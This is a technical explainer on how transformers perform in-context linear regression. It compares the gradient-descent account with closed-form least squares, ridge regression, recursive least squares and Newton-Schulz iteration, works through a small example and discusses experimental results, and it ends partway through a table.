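# In-context learning without a learning rate: closed-form solvers, Newton-like iteration and task vectors

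## In-context regression and the step size in the gradient-descent account

A model does in-context learning when examples in its input improve its predictions without changing its trained weights. This is best known from large language models. Given a few French words with their English translations, and then another French word, a large language model will usually translate it, although nobody has adjusted the model for that task. These models are transformers, which are neural networks that pass a sequence of vectors, called tokens, through a stack of layers. In these layers, an operation called attention lets each token use information from the others.

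Researchers disagree about the computation that turns the examples into a better prediction. One well-known proposal, from *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022), is that the layers run gradient descent, the same kind of procedure used to train the network, on a small model that exists only in the network's activations. Gradient descent needs a learning rate, which sets how far each update moves, so if the proposal is right, some weight or activation in the network should act as the learning rate. Other methods arrive at the same predictions without one. Most of the work that tries to tell the methods apart uses linear regression, where the right answer and the behaviour of each method are known in advance.

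### Regression in a prompt

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, set up the experiment that much later work follows. They draw a weight vector w and inputs x₁, x₂, … from a 20-dimensional Gaussian distribution and compute each output as y = w·x. The prompt lists the input-output pairs and ends with a query input whose output the model has to predict. Because every prompt uses a new w, the model cannot store the answer in its trained weights and has to work out w, or something that serves as well, from the pairs in the prompt.

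Garg and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer with 9.5 million parameters for 500,000 steps, using 64 prompts per step. With 20 examples in the prompt, exactly enough to determine w, the model's squared error (divided by the dimension) was 0.02, and with 40 examples it was 0.0006. The best possible method has zero error from the twentieth example on. The model could not have achieved its results by memorizing the 32 million weight vectors it saw in training, because they calculated that even the best match among them would leave an error of about 0.2.

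A much smaller problem is enough to follow the arithmetic, and it will serve for every mechanism in turn. It has two examples in two dimensions:

- x₁ = (2, 0) with y₁ = 2
- x₂ = (0, 1) with y₂ = 3
- the query is (1, 1)

### Least squares, gradient descent and the stability limit

The squared loss measures how badly a candidate weight vector w fits the examples:

L(w) = ½ Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Ordinary least squares is the w that makes this as small as possible, with the smallest norm if there are several. (A penalty on the size of w leads to the ridge solution instead.) Let X be the matrix whose rows are the example inputs and y the list of outputs. The gradient of the loss, which points in the direction of steepest increase, is then

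∇L(w) = Sw − Xᵀy, with S = XᵀX.

The data matrix S is the sum of each input's outer product with itself, and is also the curvature of the loss. The gradient is zero at the minimum, so the least-squares solution satisfies Sw = Xᵀy.

In the example, S = diag(4, 1) and Xᵀy = 2·(2, 0) + 3·(0, 1) = (4, 3). The equations 4w₁ = 4 and w₂ = 3 give w = (1, 3), so the correct prediction for the query is 1 + 3 = 4.

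Gradient descent starts from some w, usually zero, and updates it repeatedly instead of solving the equations. Each update is w ← w − η∇L(w), where η is the learning rate, or step size. At w = 0, the gradient is −(4, 3), so one step gives w = (4η, 3η) and a prediction of 7η, which is 2.8 at η = 0.4 and 1.75 at η = 0.25.

*CausalLM Is Not Optimal for In-Context Learning* (Ding, Levinboim and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard result that each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the solution by a fixed matrix, which is I − ηS for the loss as written here. Along a direction in which S has eigenvalue λ, each step therefore multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ. The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires η to be less than 2/λ. This limit is tightest for the largest eigenvalue of S, so gradient descent is stable only if η is below 2 divided by that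 eigenvalue. In the example the eigenvalues are 4 and 1, so the limit is 0.5.

| Steps | Prediction at η = 0.25 | Prediction at η = 0.4 | Prediction at η = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | 2.80 | 4.20 |
| 2 | 2.31 | 2.56 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 2.73 | 3.57 | 6.55 |
| 5 | 3.29 | 3.84 | 9.35 |
| 10 | 3.83 | 3.98 | −24.93 |

At η = 0.25 the first weight is exactly right after one step, because 1 − 0.25·4 = 0, and only the second weight needs more steps. At η = 0.4 both errors shrink by a factor of 0.6 per step. The first error also changes sign each time, so the prediction dips at the second step before it recovers. No constant step size shrinks both errors faster than this. At η = 0.6 the prediction after one step is closer to 4 than with either of the other step sizes, but the method then diverges.

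The condition number, the largest eigenvalue of S divided by the smallest, measures how much this compromise slows convergence. Here it is 4, and ten steps with the best constant η cut the error a hundredfold. At a condition number of 100, the same reduction takes about 230 steps, because the steep direction keeps η small and the estimate then hardly moves along the flat direction at each step.

The value of η depends on how the loss is scaled. Unless otherwise noted, η here goes with the loss ½Σ(error)², not divided by the number of examples n. Ding and colleagues divide the loss by n, as do von Oswald and colleagues (2022). With two examples this halves the gradient, so the step of 0.4 becomes 0.8 and the stability limit moves from 0.5 to 1. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, leave out the factor ½, which doubles the gradient,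 so the step of 0.4 becomes 0.2. The predictions are identical in all three cases.

### Linear attention

An attention layer multiplies each token by trained matrices to produce three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score. In the standard transformer, the softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The layer then takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by another trained matrix P, the projection, and adds the result to the token.

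Linear attention leaves out the softmax and uses the raw scores as weights. This looks like a small change, but it makes the sum easy to rearrange. For a query q,

Σ vᵢ (kᵢ·q) = (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q,

so the layer can first collect all keys and values into one matrix and apply that matrix to the query afterwards. *Transformers are RNNs (2020)*, which introduced the linear transformer, exploited this to run attention as a recurrent network: the matrix is a state, and each new token adds its own vkᵀ to it. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that the result is formally equivalent to a design from the early 1990s in which one network writes the weights of another.

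With the example inputs as keys and the outputs as values, the state is 2·(2, 0) = (4, 0) after the first pair and (4, 3) after the second. Applying it to the query (1, 1) gives 7. The state is the vector Xᵀy from the gradient above, so 7 is also the prediction after one gradient step from zero with η = 1. *Neural Differential Equations for Learning to Program Neural Nets (2022)* describes the additive rule as having a fixed learning rate of 1.0. This rate is twice the stability limit for this data, so a useful layer has to scale its output down.

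### One layer, one gradient step

The central result of the gradient-descent account is that the trained matrices of a linear attention layer can provide exactly this scaling. Von Oswald and colleagues proved this in 2022 for prompts in which each token holds a complete pair (x, y). *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to sequences in which the model predicts every next element, and its Proposition 1 is the convenient form to work through.

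The data are a sequence of vectors s₁, s₂, …, and the small model inside the network is a matrix Φ that predicts each element from the one before. Every consecutive pair in the sequence is a training example, with the earlier element as input and the later one as target. The token at position t has three slots: an initial prediction Φ₀sₜ, the current element sₜ, and the previous element sₜ₋₁. Proposition 1 fixes two matrix products:

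- PWᵥ, the projection times the value matrix, has (0, ηI, −ηΦ₀) as its first row of blocks and zeros elsewhere.
- WₖᵀW_q, the key matrix transposed times the query matrix, has a single nonzero block, the identity, which pairs the previous element held in one token with the current element held in another.

When the layer processes a token at position i, the first product turns it into η(sᵢ − Φ₀sᵢ₋₁), the initial model's error on that example multiplied by η. The second product yields the score sᵢ₋₁·sₜ, the overlap between the example's input and the current input. Attention multiplies the two and sums over the examples, which gives −η∇L(Φ₀)sₜ. Adding this total to the first slot changes the stored prediction from Φ₀sₜ to (Φ₀ − η∇L(Φ₀))sₜ, which is what the small model would predict after one step of gradient descent. The network updates this prediction without ever writing out the small model's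 updated weights.

For the running example, let xᵢ be the previous element, yᵢ its target and the query the current input, with initial weights of zero. The scaled errors are 2η and 3η, and their overlaps with the query are 2 and 1, so the layer returns 2(2η) + 1(3η) = 7η. If the blocks marked ηI contain 0.4, it returns 2.8.

A learning-rate attribution claims that a particular weight, activation or fitted number in a network acts as the learning rate of an algorithm the network runs in context. Here the claim has a definite meaning, and the learning rate is η. However, as von Oswald and colleagues noted in 2022, one can multiply PWᵥ by any nonzero number and divide the key-query product by the same number without changing any output, so only the combined scale of the two products is fixed. To compare a trained layer with their construction, they first rescaled the key-query product so that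 its diagonal averaged 1, and moved the factor into PWᵥ. After this correction, in a looped network that applies one layer three times, they could identify a diagonal entry of PWᵥ that "functions as the learning rate".

### Evidence from trained layers

The 2022 experiments tested whether a layer that can carry out a gradient step learns to do so in training. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on noiseless prompts of ten examples in ten dimensions, and compared it with one step of gradient descent from zero. They searched for the η that minimized gradient descent's own loss on 10,000 tasks, and did not tune it to imitate the network. The trained layer and gradient descent still had the same loss. On 10,000 further tasks, they agreed almost perfectly in their predictions and in how those predictions changed with the query. After the rescaling, the trained weights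 matched the construction, and the average of the two sets of weights performed as well as either.

So nobody put η into the layer by hand. Training settled on it, and the value it finds reflects the tasks it saw, since it is the step that reduces the loss best on average. (A proof in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner (2023)* confirms that a one-layer linear network of this kind can do no better than one such step.)

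A stricter test is to change the data after training. When von Oswald and colleagues widened the range of the inputs, the loss of the trained layer rose steeply, and so did that of gradient descent with its old η, because larger inputs lower the stability limit. If both inputs in the running example double and the true weights remain (1, 3), the outputs become 4 and 6, S becomes diag(16, 4), and the limit falls from 0.5 to 0.125. A step of 0.25, which was below the old limit, is now above it and gives a first prediction of 7, while least squares still gives 4. A network with a fixed step built into its weights should fail on enlarged inputs in this way, and the single linear layer did. This is better evidence than a match on familiar data, where quite different methods can agree.

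The 2023 experiments gave similar results for next-element prediction. von Oswald and colleagues could fit the outputs of a trained single layer perfectly with one gradient step if they fitted both the initial weights Φ₀ and η.

Ding and colleagues proved that a stack of L such layers performs L steps of gradient descent if all the examples can attend to each other. Most language models use causal attention, in which a token sees only itself and earlier tokens. The early positions then make their updates from very few examples, and later positions inherit the resulting bias. The stack converges to the result of a different procedure, which takes the examples one at a time with a step size that never decays. That result need not approach the least-squares solution, even as the number of examples grows without limit. The difference does not appear in the running example, because its two inputs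 are at right angles and do not interfere. In practice, trained deep networks do better than either description suggests. The multi-layer networks of 2022 generally outperformed the same number of plain gradient steps, and von Oswald and colleagues could match them only with a variant that also transforms the inputs at each layer. This variant has a step size and a second constant to fit for each layer, so a five-layer network required ten fitted numbers.

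The construction also needs tokens that hold both an input and its output, whereas an ordinary prompt presents them separately. In a two-layer network that received them separately, von Oswald and colleagues found signs that the first layer, which needed the softmax, copied each output next to its input. The network as a whole then matched one gradient step rather than two, so the number of layers is not a reliable measure of the number of steps.

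### Reaching the answer by another route

A single gradient step describes one linear layer, but not larger transformers, which can compute the answer in more ways. A simple baseline in Garg and colleagues' experiment averages the products yᵢxᵢ and uses the result as the weight vector. This is one gradient step from zero, with η = 1 and the loss divided by n, and it performed far worse than their 12-layer model. Akyürek and colleagues found that a 16-layer transformer agreed much more closely with least squares than with one gradient step.

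Many steps of gradient descent would also approach the least-squares solution. But the exact solution requires a division, and Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, points out that gradient descent approximates division by repeated multiplication and addition, the operations that attention provides. Layer normalisation, another component of transformers, performs division directly by dividing a vector by its standard deviation. If an earlier step has made that deviation proportional to the variance of the inputs, layer normalisation produces the quotient that the exact solution requires.

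In a second paper, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer*, Hagiwara (2026) trained very small networks, with two layers and four-dimensional tokens, to fit a straight line to 50 points. In two of the ten training runs reported, the normalisation factor closely tracked the reciprocal of the input variance, as the exact formula requires. Hagiwara analysed one of these two networks and found that its output had the form of the closed-form solution, with a mean squared error of 0.000058 against the least-squares line. An appendix compares this network with four steps of gradient descent. With a step size of η = 0.5, gradient descent has practically the same error, 0.000061, while at η = 0.4 its error is 0.000425.

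This is one run of ten, and the training target was the least-squares prediction itself, which may favour the exact method, but the result is still a useful warning about fitted step sizes. Anyone who had only this network's error could have reported that it takes four steps at a learning rate of 0.5, and the estimate would have looked precise because neighbouring values fit much worse. Hagiwara writes the loss as a sum over the 50 points, but a rate of 0.5 would then be far above the stability limit of about 0.04, so the reported errors make sense only if the loss is averaged over the points.

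The small example allows the same mistake. A single gradient step at η = 4/7 predicts exactly 4 for the query (1, 1), but its weights, about (2.29, 1.71), are wrong, as a second query such as (1, 0) would show. A solver that divides 4 by 4 and 3 by 1 also predicts 4, without using η. A trained network that reaches 4 in that way may therefore have no learning rate to find, even though an observer can fit one to its output.

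## Closed-form least squares and the estimator that trained transformers match

Gradient descent approaches the solution of Sw = Xᵀy in steps. One can also solve these equations directly, and then no step size appears. The direct solution has two weaknesses: S has no inverse when there are fewer examples than dimensions, and any noise in the outputs passes straight into the weights. Ridge regression deals with both by adding a penalty on the size of w. It minimises

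Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²,

where λ is the ridge penalty. (In the previous section λ stood for an eigenvalue of S. From here on it is always the penalty.) Setting the gradient to zero gives

w = (S + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy.

This inverse exists for any λ above zero, whatever the examples are. As λ falls towards zero, the result approaches the ordinary least squares solution, or the smallest such weight vector when several fit equally well.

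In the running example, adding λ = 1 to the diagonal of S gives diag(5, 2). The weights are then 4/5 and 3/2, and the prediction for the query (1, 1) is 2.3 instead of 4. With λ = 0.01, the prediction is about 3.97. Along a direction in which S has eigenvalue s, ridge regression keeps the fraction s/(s + λ) of the least-squares weight. At λ = 1, it keeps 80% of the first weight and half of the second, because the second example has the smaller input and so constrains its weight less.

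Each penalty λ gives a different w, whereas gradient descent run to convergence reaches the same w for every stable learning rate η. The penalty corresponds to a learning rate only when λ is very large. Then S + λI is nearly λI, so the ridge solution is nearly Xᵀy/λ, which is one gradient step from zero with η = 1/λ. At λ = 100 the ridge prediction is 0.068, and one step at η = 0.01 gives 0.07.

### The Bayesian reading of the penalty

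Suppose that a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance τ² generates each entry of w, and that every output carries Gaussian noise with variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the probability of w given the examples is, up to a constant,

−Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²/(2σ²) − ‖w‖²/(2τ²).

Multiplying the log posterior by −2σ² gives, up to a constant, the ridge objective with λ = σ²/τ². The posterior is Gaussian, so its peak is also its mean, and predicting with the posterior mean gives the smallest expected squared error. Akram and Vikalo (2024), in *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators*, add that even without the Gaussian assumption, ridge regression with this λ has the lowest mean squared error of all estimators that combine the outputs linearly.

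A transformer trained to minimise squared error on such tasks therefore has a known target, and the task distribution fixes the target's λ. Without noise, σ² is zero, so the target is ordinary least squares. The value of λ, like that of η, depends on how the loss is scaled. *Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides the loss by the number of examples N and uses a prior variance of 1/d, where d is the dimension, so the same optimum becomes λ = dσ²/N.

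### Recursive least squares and the gain

If examples arrive one at a time, it is wasteful to invert the matrix again after each one. Let P be the inverse of λI plus the outer products of the inputs seen so far. A new input x adds xxᵀ to the matrix under the inverse, and the Sherman-Morrison formula gives the new inverse from the old one. For any invertible matrix A,

(A + uvᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ − A⁻¹uvᵀA⁻¹ / (1 + vᵀA⁻¹u).

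With A⁻¹ = P and u = v = x, this becomes

P′ = P − Px xᵀP / (1 + xᵀPx),

where P′ is the updated matrix. The only division is by a single number. Multiplying P′ by x gives the gain,

g = P′x = Px / (1 + xᵀPx).

The update of the weights follows in two steps. The old weights satisfy P⁻¹w = Xᵀy, so the new weights w′ must satisfy P′⁻¹w′ = P⁻¹w + xy. Replacing P⁻¹ by P′⁻¹ − xxᵀ turns the right-hand side into P′⁻¹w + x(y − x·w), and multiplying by P′ leaves

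w′ = w + g (y − x·w).

This is recursive least squares, in which the new weights are the old weights plus the gain times the prediction error. The table shows the recursion at λ = 1, starting from w = 0 and P = I. The third row shows the update if the correct answer to the query then arrives as another example.

| New example | Error before the update | Gain | Weights afterwards | Prediction for (1, 1) |
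|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) with output 2 | 2 | (0.4, 0) | (0.8, 0) | 0.8 |
| (0, 1) with output 3 | 3 | (0, 0.5) | (0.8, 1.5) | 2.3 |
| (1, 1) with output 4 | 1.7 | (0.12, 0.29) | (1.0, 2.0) | 3.0 |

After each row the weights are exactly the ridge solution for the examples so far.

The update closely resembles online gradient descent, which takes one example at a time and sets w′ = w + ηx(y − x·w), but it uses P′ in place of η. The gain is 0.2 times the input in the first row and 0.5 times the input in the second, so no constant η reproduces both. In the third row, the gain and the input point in different directions. A gradient step on (1, 1) would move both weights equally, but recursive least squares moves the second weight 2.5 times as far as the first, because the earlier examples determined the first weight more precisely.

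So there is a step here, but it is a matrix, and the inputs and λ determine it completely. It also shrinks as examples accumulate. In one dimension, with every input equal to 1 and λ = 1, the successive gains are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. From outside this would look like gradient descent with a carefully chosen decay schedule, although nobody chose one. (Some sequence layers, such as the mesa-layer discussed later, rest on this recursion by design.)

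### Two constructions

Akyürek and colleagues were the first to investigate systematically which of these methods a trained transformer resembles. They began by proving that a transformer can carry out both. They set the weights by hand to build single layers that copy numbers between tokens, apply a linear map, multiply matrices, or divide by a scalar. The multiplication relies on the curvature of GeLU, the network's activation function, because GeLU(a + b) − GeLU(a) − GeLU(b) is nearly proportional to ab for small a and b. The division uses layer normalisation.

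They used these parts to build one gradient step on one example and one Sherman-Morrison update. Both need a constant number of layers. The gradient step needs a hidden size (the number of entries in each token's vector) of order d, while the Sherman-Morrison update needs order d² because the network has to hold a d × d matrix.

The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but do not show whether training finds them. The trained models probably do not use the second construction as written, because it needs a separate group of about a dozen layers for each example, with one operation per layer. Forty examples would take several hundred layers, while the largest models in the experiments had 16. For straight lines, which need no matrix inverse, Hagiwara's *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) builds the closed form directly into a transformer with masked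 linear attention.

### Which estimator the predictions match

Akyürek and colleagues used two measures to compare a trained model with a textbook method. The first, squared prediction difference, is the average squared gap between the model's and the method's predictions for the same prompt and query. The second is the squared distance between the method's weights and the model's implied weights, which are the weights the model behaves as if it had found. To calculate the implied weights, they kept the examples fixed, collected the model's predictions for many different queries, and fitted a linear function to them. The coefficients of that function are the implied weights.

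Comparing implied weights can show that two predictors agree at a single query only by coincidence, as when the gradient step at η = 4/7 in the previous section gave the correct prediction. When results are averaged over many queries, however, comparing weights adds little to comparing predictions. If both predictors are linear and the queries come from a standard Gaussian, the expected squared prediction difference equals the squared distance between the weights, so agreement on both measures counts as a single piece of evidence.

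Akyürek and colleagues' main model had 16 layers, a hidden size of 512 and 4 attention heads, which gave the lowest validation loss in a search over model sizes. They trained it for 500,000 steps on prompts of 40 pairs, with Gaussian weights and inputs and no noise. In the main comparison, which used eight-dimensional inputs, the squared difference between the model's predictions and those of ordinary least squares was less than 0.01 for almost any number of examples. The predictions of nearest-neighbour averaging, one step of gradient descent on all examples, and one pass of online gradient descent were all clearly further from the model's.

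The result was most informative with fewer than eight examples, when infinitely many weight vectors fit the data perfectly. After only the first pair of the running example, any w of the form (1, c) predicts correctly, and least squares picks the smallest, (1, 0). The trained model's predictions were consistent with this smallest-norm choice. The Bayesian reading explains why, since a prior centred on zero favours small weights. But gradient descent from zero, run to convergence, ends at the same vector, so the match does not favour a closed-form solver. The comparison is strong evidence against a single gradient step. It did not include gradient descent with many steps over the whole prompt, so it provides little evidence about that method.

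The match is also inexact. A least-squares prediction is a linear function of the query, but in an appendix, Akyürek and colleagues found that a linear function fits the trained model's predictions imperfectly when there are few examples, and that the fit improves only gradually with more.

### Noise and the penalty

Under the Bayesian reading, a model given noisy outputs should match ridge regression with penalty λ = σ²/τ², where σ² is the noise variance and τ² is the prior variance. This penalty minimises the expected error. Akyürek and colleagues varied both variances and compared the model with ridge regression at several penalties. For every combination of variances, λ = σ²/τ² fitted the model best.

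This λ is fitted from outside, like a fitted learning rate, but it is better supported because theory predicts its value in advance and the fitted value follows when the noise changes. It could still be a constant that training has built into the weights. Bai and colleagues tested a harder case by training one transformer on tasks at two noise levels, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5, for which the optimal penalties differ by a factor of 25. The transformer came close to the best possible error on both kinds of task, and with 20 examples it did better across the two than ridge regression with any single λ. Transformers trained at only one noise level did well there and worse at the other. The effective penalty in the model trained on both must therefore depend on the prompt. Bai and colleagues show how a transformer could do this by computing ridge solutions at several penalties on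 some of the examples and selecting the one that best predicts the rest, but their experiment does not establish that the trained model works this way.

Garg and colleagues trained a model on prompts that used only 10,000 distinct weight vectors. On new weight vectors, with twice as many examples as dimensions, its error was similar to the usual model's, while the best match among the 10,000 would have given an error of about 0.5. A Bayesian predictor whose prior contained only those 10,000 vectors would therefore do badly on a new one. The model had generalised from those vectors to the distribution they were drawn from, which is what the Gaussian prior in the ridge formula describes.

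### Model size and context length

The estimator that a transformer matches best depends on the model's size. In noiseless experiments, Akyürek and colleagues found that one-layer models were closest to a single gradient step, though still not close to it. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and models with eight or more layers to ordinary least squares. Increasing the hidden size produced a similar shift. Ridge-like predictions needed a hidden size of only 16 when the input dimension d was 8 and 32 when it was 16, well below the 64 and 256 entries in a d × d matrix alone.

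These tasks contained no noise, so the optimal penalty was zero, and the ridge-like behaviour of the smaller models cannot be an optimal response to noise. It looks more like an unfinished computation, because stopping gradient descent early also leaves the weights too small, especially where S is small. In the running example, two steps at η = 0.25 predict 2.31, and ridge regression at λ = 1 predicts 2.30. The weights differ, at (1, 1.31) for gradient descent and (0.8, 1.5) for ridge regression, but a model somewhere between them could be mistaken for either.

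Akram and Vikalo found a comparable progression in state estimation, which is more general than regression because the unknown vector, called the state, can change between observations, as a vehicle's position does. The standard method for linear systems is the Kalman filter, which also updates its estimate by a gain times an error. If the state stays fixed, the filter reduces to recursive least squares with λ = σ²/τ². Otherwise, each change in the state adds uncertainty, and the gain no longer shrinks towards zero.

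In one set of experiments, the state had two dimensions and moved nonlinearly, and the prompts contained 40 observations. One of the strong baselines was a particle filter, which tracks many weighted guesses of the state. The table gives the mean squared difference between the transformer's predictions and each method's, for models with a hidden size of 512. α is the learning rate of online gradient descent in Akram and Vikalo's convention and equals half of η as used here.

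| Layers | Particle filter | Online gradient descent, α = 0.01 | Online gradient descent, α = 0.05 | Ridge, λ = 0.01 | Ridge, λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.266 | 1.001 | 0.748 | 0.746 |
| 2 | 0.227 | 0.243 | 0.181 | 0.169 | 0.169 |
| 4 | 0.108 | 0.360 | 0.180 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| 8 | 0.034 | 0.397 | 0.192 | 0.289 | 0.289 |
| 16 | 0.034 | 0.427 | 0.220 | 0.319 | 0.319 |

The closest match follows the familiar order, from gradient descent for the smallest model to ridge regression and then to a method close to the best available, which supports the general finding that the best match depends on model size. But the evidence for labeling the small models this way is weak. The two-layer model is only slightly closer to ridge regression than to gradient descent at α = 0.05, and it is not very close to either. The two ridge columns are almost identical because penalties this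 small hardly matter with 40 observations of a two-dimensional state, so the match does not identify λ. Which of the two learning rates matches better also differs between the one-layer and two-layer models.

For their main experiments, Akram and Vikalo chose the α that brought gradient descent closest to the transformer. This gives weaker grounds for attributing a learning rate to the transformer than the method of von Oswald and colleagues in 2022, who tuned η to minimize gradient descent's own loss before comparing it with the transformer.

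Context length has a similar effect. In linear systems with stable dynamics, a 32-layer transformer was closest to online gradient descent with α = 0.01 when the prompt was short, and approached the Kalman filter as the prompt grew. Its weights were the same at both lengths, so a change in the best match doesn't necessarily mean that the network switched algorithms. The best match also depended on how much information the prompt contained. When Akram and Vikalo withheld both the state-transition rule and the noise levels, the predictions resembled gradient descent for an eight-dimensional state and the Kalman filter for a two-dimensional one.

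### Several procedures, one estimator

An estimator is a rule that assigns a weight vector to each set of examples, and an algorithm is a way of computing that vector. Solving the ridge equations directly, running recursive least squares, and running gradient descent on the ridge objective until it converges all give the same weights, so we cannot tell these algorithms apart by comparing their final predictions or the weights those predictions imply.

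Bai and colleagues make this concrete by constructing a transformer that computes ridge regression through gradient descent. Each attention layer performs one step, and the number of layers needed to bring the error below ε is at most

L = ⌈2κ log(BₓB_w/(2ε))⌉ + 1.

Here κ is the condition number after the penalty is added to every eigenvalue, Bₓ is a bound on the length of the inputs, and B_w is twice a bound on the length of the ridge solution. In the running example, κ is 4 without a penalty and 2.5 at λ = 1. To guarantee an error of one hundredth of the initial bound, the formula requires 38 layers without the penalty and 25 with it. Bai and colleagues note that the earlier closed-form construction has no explicit error bound of this kind.

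*How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (2023) proves that a causal transformer can approximate the ridge solution at every position at once, using the examples up to that position, with each attention layer again approximating one gradient step. The bias that Ding and colleagues found in causal models is specific to their stack of linear layers.

Depth provides some evidence against plain gradient descent. With eight random Gaussian examples in eight dimensions, the condition number of S is typically above 100, and the formula then gives more than 900 layers. This is only an upper bound, but a 16-layer model that stays close to least squares on such prompts is unlikely to be taking one plain gradient step per layer. It could still be using a faster iterative method. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023)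 looks for such methods by reading out a prediction after every layer, as the next section describes.

### Probes for intermediate quantities

Outputs alone cannot show how a model computes its predictions, so Akyürek and colleagues also examined the hidden states. They froze a model trained on four-dimensional problems and trained a second, small network, called a probe, to recover the vector Xᵀy and the least-squares weights from each layer.

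The probes recovered Xᵀy around layer 7 and the weights around layer 12, as one would expect if the network computes the weights from Xᵀy. A nonlinear probe did better than a linear one, so the network stores these quantities less directly than the hand-built constructions do. As a control, Akyürek and colleagues probed a model trained on tasks that all had the same w, so it had nothing to learn from the prompt. The probes did considerably worse on this model.

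This makes it more plausible that the model estimates a weight vector in some form. It does not identify the algorithm, because the probes tested for quantities that the candidate methods share. For example, Xᵀy appears in both the least-squares equations and the first gradient. The matrix P would have been more informative to probe for, since recursive least squares uses it and plain gradient descent does not.

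### Changing the data after training

Prompts from outside the training distribution provide another test of this description. If a transformer implements least squares, its predictions should still match those of least squares on such prompts.

*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) tests whether trained transformers compute the same function as least squares. If they do, both should be vulnerable to the same attacks, which change the input features to move the prediction to a chosen wrong value. Attacks designed against least squares had similar effects on some kinds of transformer but not on others. Attacks designed against transformers often left the transformer and least squares with very different predictions, and the gap widened as the chosen value moved further from the training distribution. The trained transformers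 evidently have weaknesses that least squares lacks.

*Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) changes the targets instead. It trains a 12-layer transformer on noiseless problems with 20 equations and 5 unknowns, then varies the distribution of the targets while keeping the distribution of the data matrix's eigenvalues fixed. The transformer's accuracy was brittle under this change, unlike that of gradient descent. The paper's convolutional model, applied iteratively, had 10,000 times less error on the unfamiliar targets.

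The test is severe because every method discussed so far scales its predictions in proportion to the outputs. If both outputs in the running example double, the least-squares prediction doubles from 4 to 8, the ridge prediction at λ = 1 from 2.3 to 4.6, and the first gradient step at η = 0.4 from 2.8 to 5.6. A network whose predictions don't scale this way is not running any of these methods exactly, so failing the test is as much evidence against a closed-form solver as against gradient descent.

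Other results are more favourable. Akram and Vikalo trained a model with Gaussian measurement vectors and tested it with entries drawn uniformly between 0 and 3, and its predictions stayed close to the Kalman filter's. Von Oswald and colleagues found in 2022 that their deeper networks, like the single layer described earlier, broadly followed gradient descent when the inputs or the true weights were rescaled, though the match worsened with depth. Architecture may explain part of the disagreement. A stack of linear attention layers that follows the gradient-descent construction automatically scales its predictions with the outputs. A standard transformer has softmax, activation functions and layer normalisation, so it has to learn this scaling and may succeed only over the range it saw in training.

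Hagiwara finds the experimental evidence that training produces gradient descent still unclear, and suggests that even the very small networks described earlier may reach the least-squares line by different kinds of solver in different training runs. Hagiwara drew queries from the same distribution as the training inputs and leaves unfamiliar queries for later study.

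## Newton-like iteration across layers

If a 16-layer network that matches least squares on badly conditioned prompts computes its solution in stages, each layer must make far more progress than a plain gradient step. The network could do this by approximating the inverse of the data matrix S and improving the approximation at every layer. The best-known method of this kind has no learning rate in its update, but it needs an initial approximation, whose scale partly serves the same purpose as a learning rate.

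### Computing an inverse by repetition

Newton's method for solving an equation f(m) = 0 replaces f by its tangent at the current guess and moves to the point where the tangent crosses zero. The update is m ← m − f(m)/f′(m). To find the reciprocal of a number s, take f(m) = 1/m − s, whose derivative is −1/m². The update then becomes

m ← 2m − sm²,

which needs no division. With s = 4 and a first guess of 0.2, it gives 0.24 and then 0.2496, while the error 1 − 4m falls from 0.2 to 0.04 to 0.0016.

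The matrix version is the Newton-Schulz iteration, also called Iterative Newton:

M ← 2M − MSM.

The residual I − SM measures how far M is from being the inverse of S. After one update it is

I − S(2M − MSM) = I − 2SM + SMSM = (I − SM)².

Each Newton iteration squares the residual, whereas a gradient step multiplies the error by the same matrix every time. Any estimate M of (XᵀX)⁻¹ gives a weight vector w = MXᵀy, which approaches the least-squares solution as M approaches the inverse.

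A related algorithm, Newton's method for minimising a loss, multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the curvature before each update. For the squared loss, a single update with η = 1 gives the exact answer, w − S⁻¹(Sw − Xᵀy) = S⁻¹Xᵀy. The Newton-Schulz iteration computes the inverse used in this update. Methods that use curvature are called second-order, and methods that use only the gradient, such as gradient descent, are called first-order.

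### The same weights as 2ᵏ gradient steps

The iteration has an exact relation to gradient descent. Each gradient step can be written as w ← (I − ηS)w + ηXᵀy. Starting from zero, t steps therefore give

w = η (I + R + R² + … + Rᵗ⁻¹) Xᵀy, with R = I − ηS.

Now start the Newton-Schulz iteration from M₀ = ηI, so that its first residual is also R. After k iterations the residual is R raised to the power 2ᵏ, and the next update is

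Mₖ₊₁ = Mₖ(2I − SMₖ) = Mₖ(I + R^(2ᵏ)).

If Mₖ is η times the sum of the first 2ᵏ powers of R, this multiplication adds the next 2ᵏ powers to the sum. M₀ = ηI, which is η times the first power, R⁰. By induction, k iterations give exactly the weights of 2ᵏ gradient steps at rate η. S does not need to be invertible, so this also holds with fewer examples than dimensions.

In the running example, S = diag(4, 1), Xᵀy = (4, 3), and the correct prediction for the query (1, 1) is 4.

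| Iterations | Equivalent gradient steps | Prediction at η = 0.25 | Prediction at η = 0.4 | Prediction at η = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.75 | 2.80 | 4.20 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.31 | 2.56 | 1.56 |
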